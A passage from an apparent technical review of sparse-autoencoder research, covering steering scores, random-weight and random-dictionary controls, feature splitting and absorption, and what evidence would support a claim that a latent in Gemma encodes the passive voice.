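(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

for whichever of those tokens ranks highest. If that token goes from almost no chance to first place with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

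A latent for "hair" scored 0.81, and steering with it put hair into otherwise normal sentences. A latent that fires on the word "primary" scored close to zero. When Arad and colleagues turned it up far enough, Gemma wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for "was" might likewise make Gemma continue as if it had just written "was", and the next word could then be "tired" as easily as "chased".

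The researchers then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Layer | Latents in AxBench | Latents in the repeat, no filter | Latents in the repeat, filtered | ReFT-r1 | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 0.630 | 1.075 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.401 | 1.072 |

Filtered latents come close to the best learned direction at layer 20 and beat it at layer 31. But at layer 31, three quarters of the improvement over AxBench appeared before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge could explain that part of the improvement. The filter also removes concepts whose latents score poorly, while the averages for the other methods still include those concepts.

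The output score works better for words than for grammar. A latent that made Gemma write passives with many different verbs would not strongly promote any fixed set of 20 tokens, so it could score low and still control voice. A latent can also count as successful without producing correct grammar. One latent at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B promotes "have", "has", "had" and "been", and turning it up produced "I believe the answer been found so far". Arad and colleagues measure success by counting promoted tokens, so this "been" counts even though the sentence is ungrammatical. In a study of voice, "was" and "by" would also count, even in an ungrammatical sentence.

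Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, kept the AxBench test but replaced the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic, and matched each tag to the latents that best predicted it. On Gemma 2 9B, these latents steered about as well as LoRA for several forums, but not as well as prompting. Part of the gain probably came from simpler labels such as "baseball", because prompting improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. They write that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept, so the studies may not differ in this respect.

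This experiment tested topics, and its matching method would need changes to find latents for voice. The method predicts a tag when the share of a post's tokens on which a latent fires exceeds a threshold, and the lowest threshold tested is 5%. A latent that fires once in a 25-token passive sentence fires on 4% of the tokens, so the method would miss it.

Ranking latents by how well they separate two sets of texts also has limits. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several ranking methods on three tasks and found that adding more top-ranked latents did not consistently improve steering with any method. SLAM also starts from a statistical ranking, so its top latents for the passive may not be the most effective at making Gemma write passives.

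### Latents from untrained models

A language model with random weights has learned no grammar, so it makes a good control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A language model wrote a label for each sampled latent, then used the label to judge where the latent had fired. In the larger models, labels scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

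This is possible because even a random model gives each word its own fixed vector, and the residual stream carries that vector through every layer. All activations at "was" therefore share a component, and a dictionary can learn a latent for it. The label "the word 'was'" then predicts exactly where the latent fires. In a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with new random numbers every time the token occurred. Tokens such as "was" then had no consistent vector, and the labels did little better than chance.

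The experiment did not test syntax, but a latent for "was" or "by" from an untrained model could pass many tests for grammatical latents, including the LinguaLens score. Random weights are a less likely explanation for the Gemma 3 latent that promotes words for "by" in several languages, because nothing in an untrained model would make the vectors for those words similar.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in how many tokens a latent responds to. They measured this with entropy:

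entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on each distinct token. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that fires only on "was" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on "was", "were", "is" and "are" has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models and tended to be lower in the random ones. A latent for the passive should have a high entropy because it should fire on the participles of many verbs. That alone isn't enough, since a latent for all participles would have a high entropy too.

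### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized the dictionary. They trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with either the decoder directions or the encoder weights fixed at random values. In a third version, the decoder directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

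The random versions scored close to fully trained dictionaries on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for single-latent probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 for edits to facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan. None of these tests concerned grammar. The probes covered professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics.

The looser version is less random than it sounds, because a latent could still move a long way towards a real direction for the passive. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with any one direction at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The stricter versions did worse on some tests. With fixed decoder directions, editing scored 0.57 to 0.62 against about 0.72 to 0.74, and at one sparsity level the dictionary explained 58% of the variance against 85%. But single-latent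 probes on the fixed-decoder dictionary could still match those on the trained one, at 0.70.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with so many latents, some will match a concept by chance. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about ±0.02 with a given direction, but the best of 73,728 random directions should reach about 0.09. If the passive changes activations strongly, that overlap may be enough to separate passives from actives. SLAM's random-direction control is a weak test for such chance matches because it compares carefully chosen directions with arbitrary ones. A stricter control would be to run the same search on a partly random dictionary and steer with the best directions found there.

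Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial activations, for which they knew the true directions. They built these activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Dictionaries with the JumpReLU rule, which Gemma Scope uses, explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. TopK dictionaries recovered 43%. In this experiment, the most frequent 8% of directions were each active at least 3% of the time. A latent that fires once per passive sentence would be active on roughly 0.7% of tokens, which would be too rare for JumpReLU to recover but frequent enough for TopK. Real activations are not random sums, so these cutoffs may not carry over to Gemma.

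Other controls show that some latents do affect the output in predictable ways. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for latents whose most promoted tokens are similar in spelling and meaning, such as "trust" and "distrust". About a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2's dictionaries met their criteria. They ablated samples of these latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The control for each was a latent that fired at the same position and had a similar-sized effect on the activation, but promoted no such group of tokens. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, ablating the chosen latent changed the score of its top token more than ablating the control did. This is evidence that some latents control particular words, but a latent for the passive would probably fail Liu and Deng's criteria, because it would promote participles with different spellings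 and meanings.

### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary may have no single latent for the passive even if the model has a clean direction for it. One possible reason is splitting, in which several latents share the property. Suppose one latent fires on half of all passives, another on 30% and a third on the remaining 20%, and none fires on active sentences. Together they identify every passive, but individually they score only 0.67, 0.46 and 0.33 by the LinguaLens formula. A probe on all three would be much more accurate than a probe on the best one alone, which would reveal the split. In a real case, from number agreement, Solinsky and Pakhomov found eight plural-noun latents in the embeddings of Pythia 70M.

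Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the passive adds (1, 0) to a model's activation and the word "born" adds (0, 1). "Born" nearly always appears in passives, as in "She was born in May", so its activation is usually (1, 1). A dictionary with a separate latent for each part needs both latents active to reconstruct this. If the "born" latent's decoder direction is (1, 1) instead, that latent can reconstruct the activation alone, with the passive latent off. The reconstruction is equally good and uses fewer active latents, so a sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary.

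A passive latent may fire on "was chased" but not on "was born" if a separate "born" latent also encodes the passive voice. The passive latent's encoder weights could be 1 for passive voice and −1 for "born", which would give "chased" in a passive a score of 1 and "born" a score of 0. A researcher who tested only this latent would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent "was born" as passive. Ablating the passive latent would leave "was born" unchanged, while ablating the "born" latent would remove both the word and its voice.

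### Different latents from the same data

Sparse autoencoder training starts from random values, so two runs on the same activations can produce different latents. Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to the starting values among the known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. They cite Paulo and Belrose, who concluded that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

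Korznikov and colleagues' training runs suggest one reason. The training loss levelled off early, while the decoder directions were still near their random starting points. Suppose two latents, one from each of two dictionaries, start at right angles to each other and to a passive direction. If both move as far towards the passive direction as the 0.8 limit allows, each has a similarity of 0.6 with that direction but only 0.36 with the other latent. A researcher comparing the dictionaries might not recognize the two latents as equivalent.

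A passive latent found in one Gemma Scope dictionary might therefore be missing from another trained with the same settings. Finding it in several dictionaries would make it less likely to be an accident of training, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a recurring latent need not represent what its label suggests. A latent labelled "passive" might instead respond to the word "was", which is so common that a latent for it would probably appear in every training run.

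### What a claim about a passive latent needs

Lamsiyah and colleagues set out different standards of evidence for different claims. Applied to a hypothetical latent X, they might look like this:

| Claim | Strong evidence |
|---|---|
| X detects the passive | It fires on new verbs and on constructions left out of the search, such as "He got fired", and stays silent on hard negatives such as "She was tired" and "She stood by the door" |
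| X is a good predictor of voice | It matches or beats a probe on raw activations with the same labels and access to the same tokens |
| X controls voice | It produces more correct passives than a difference in means with equally careful tuning, without damaging the text |
| The model uses X for voice | Changing X has the predicted effect on other sentences too, and tests rule out other explanations, such as a route that the model doesn't normally use |

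Any edit should also leave the reconstruction error in place, as the clamping in Brinkmann and colleagues' translation experiment did. A useful check is to confirm that an edit that changes no latents returns the original activation exactly. Even an edit that preserves the error can produce an activation that never occurs naturally, so X should be set to values it takes on real passives.

Interventions on latents, like their firing, need to be tested on new constructions. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied latents for people's names in GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model has to predict which of two people receives an object. Ablating 15 highly selective latents together left the model correct on 98% of prompts, and the most selective latents tended to have the weakest effects. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the latents' effects weakened considerably, even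 where the latents still fired as before. Similarly, a latent for the passive voice could fire on "got fired" but affect the output only in sentences with "was".

When researchers can already label a property, as they can with voice, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe to predict it and a direction from raw activations to control it. A dictionary would be more useful for finding distinctions nobody had thought to label, such as one between passives that name the doer and those that don't.
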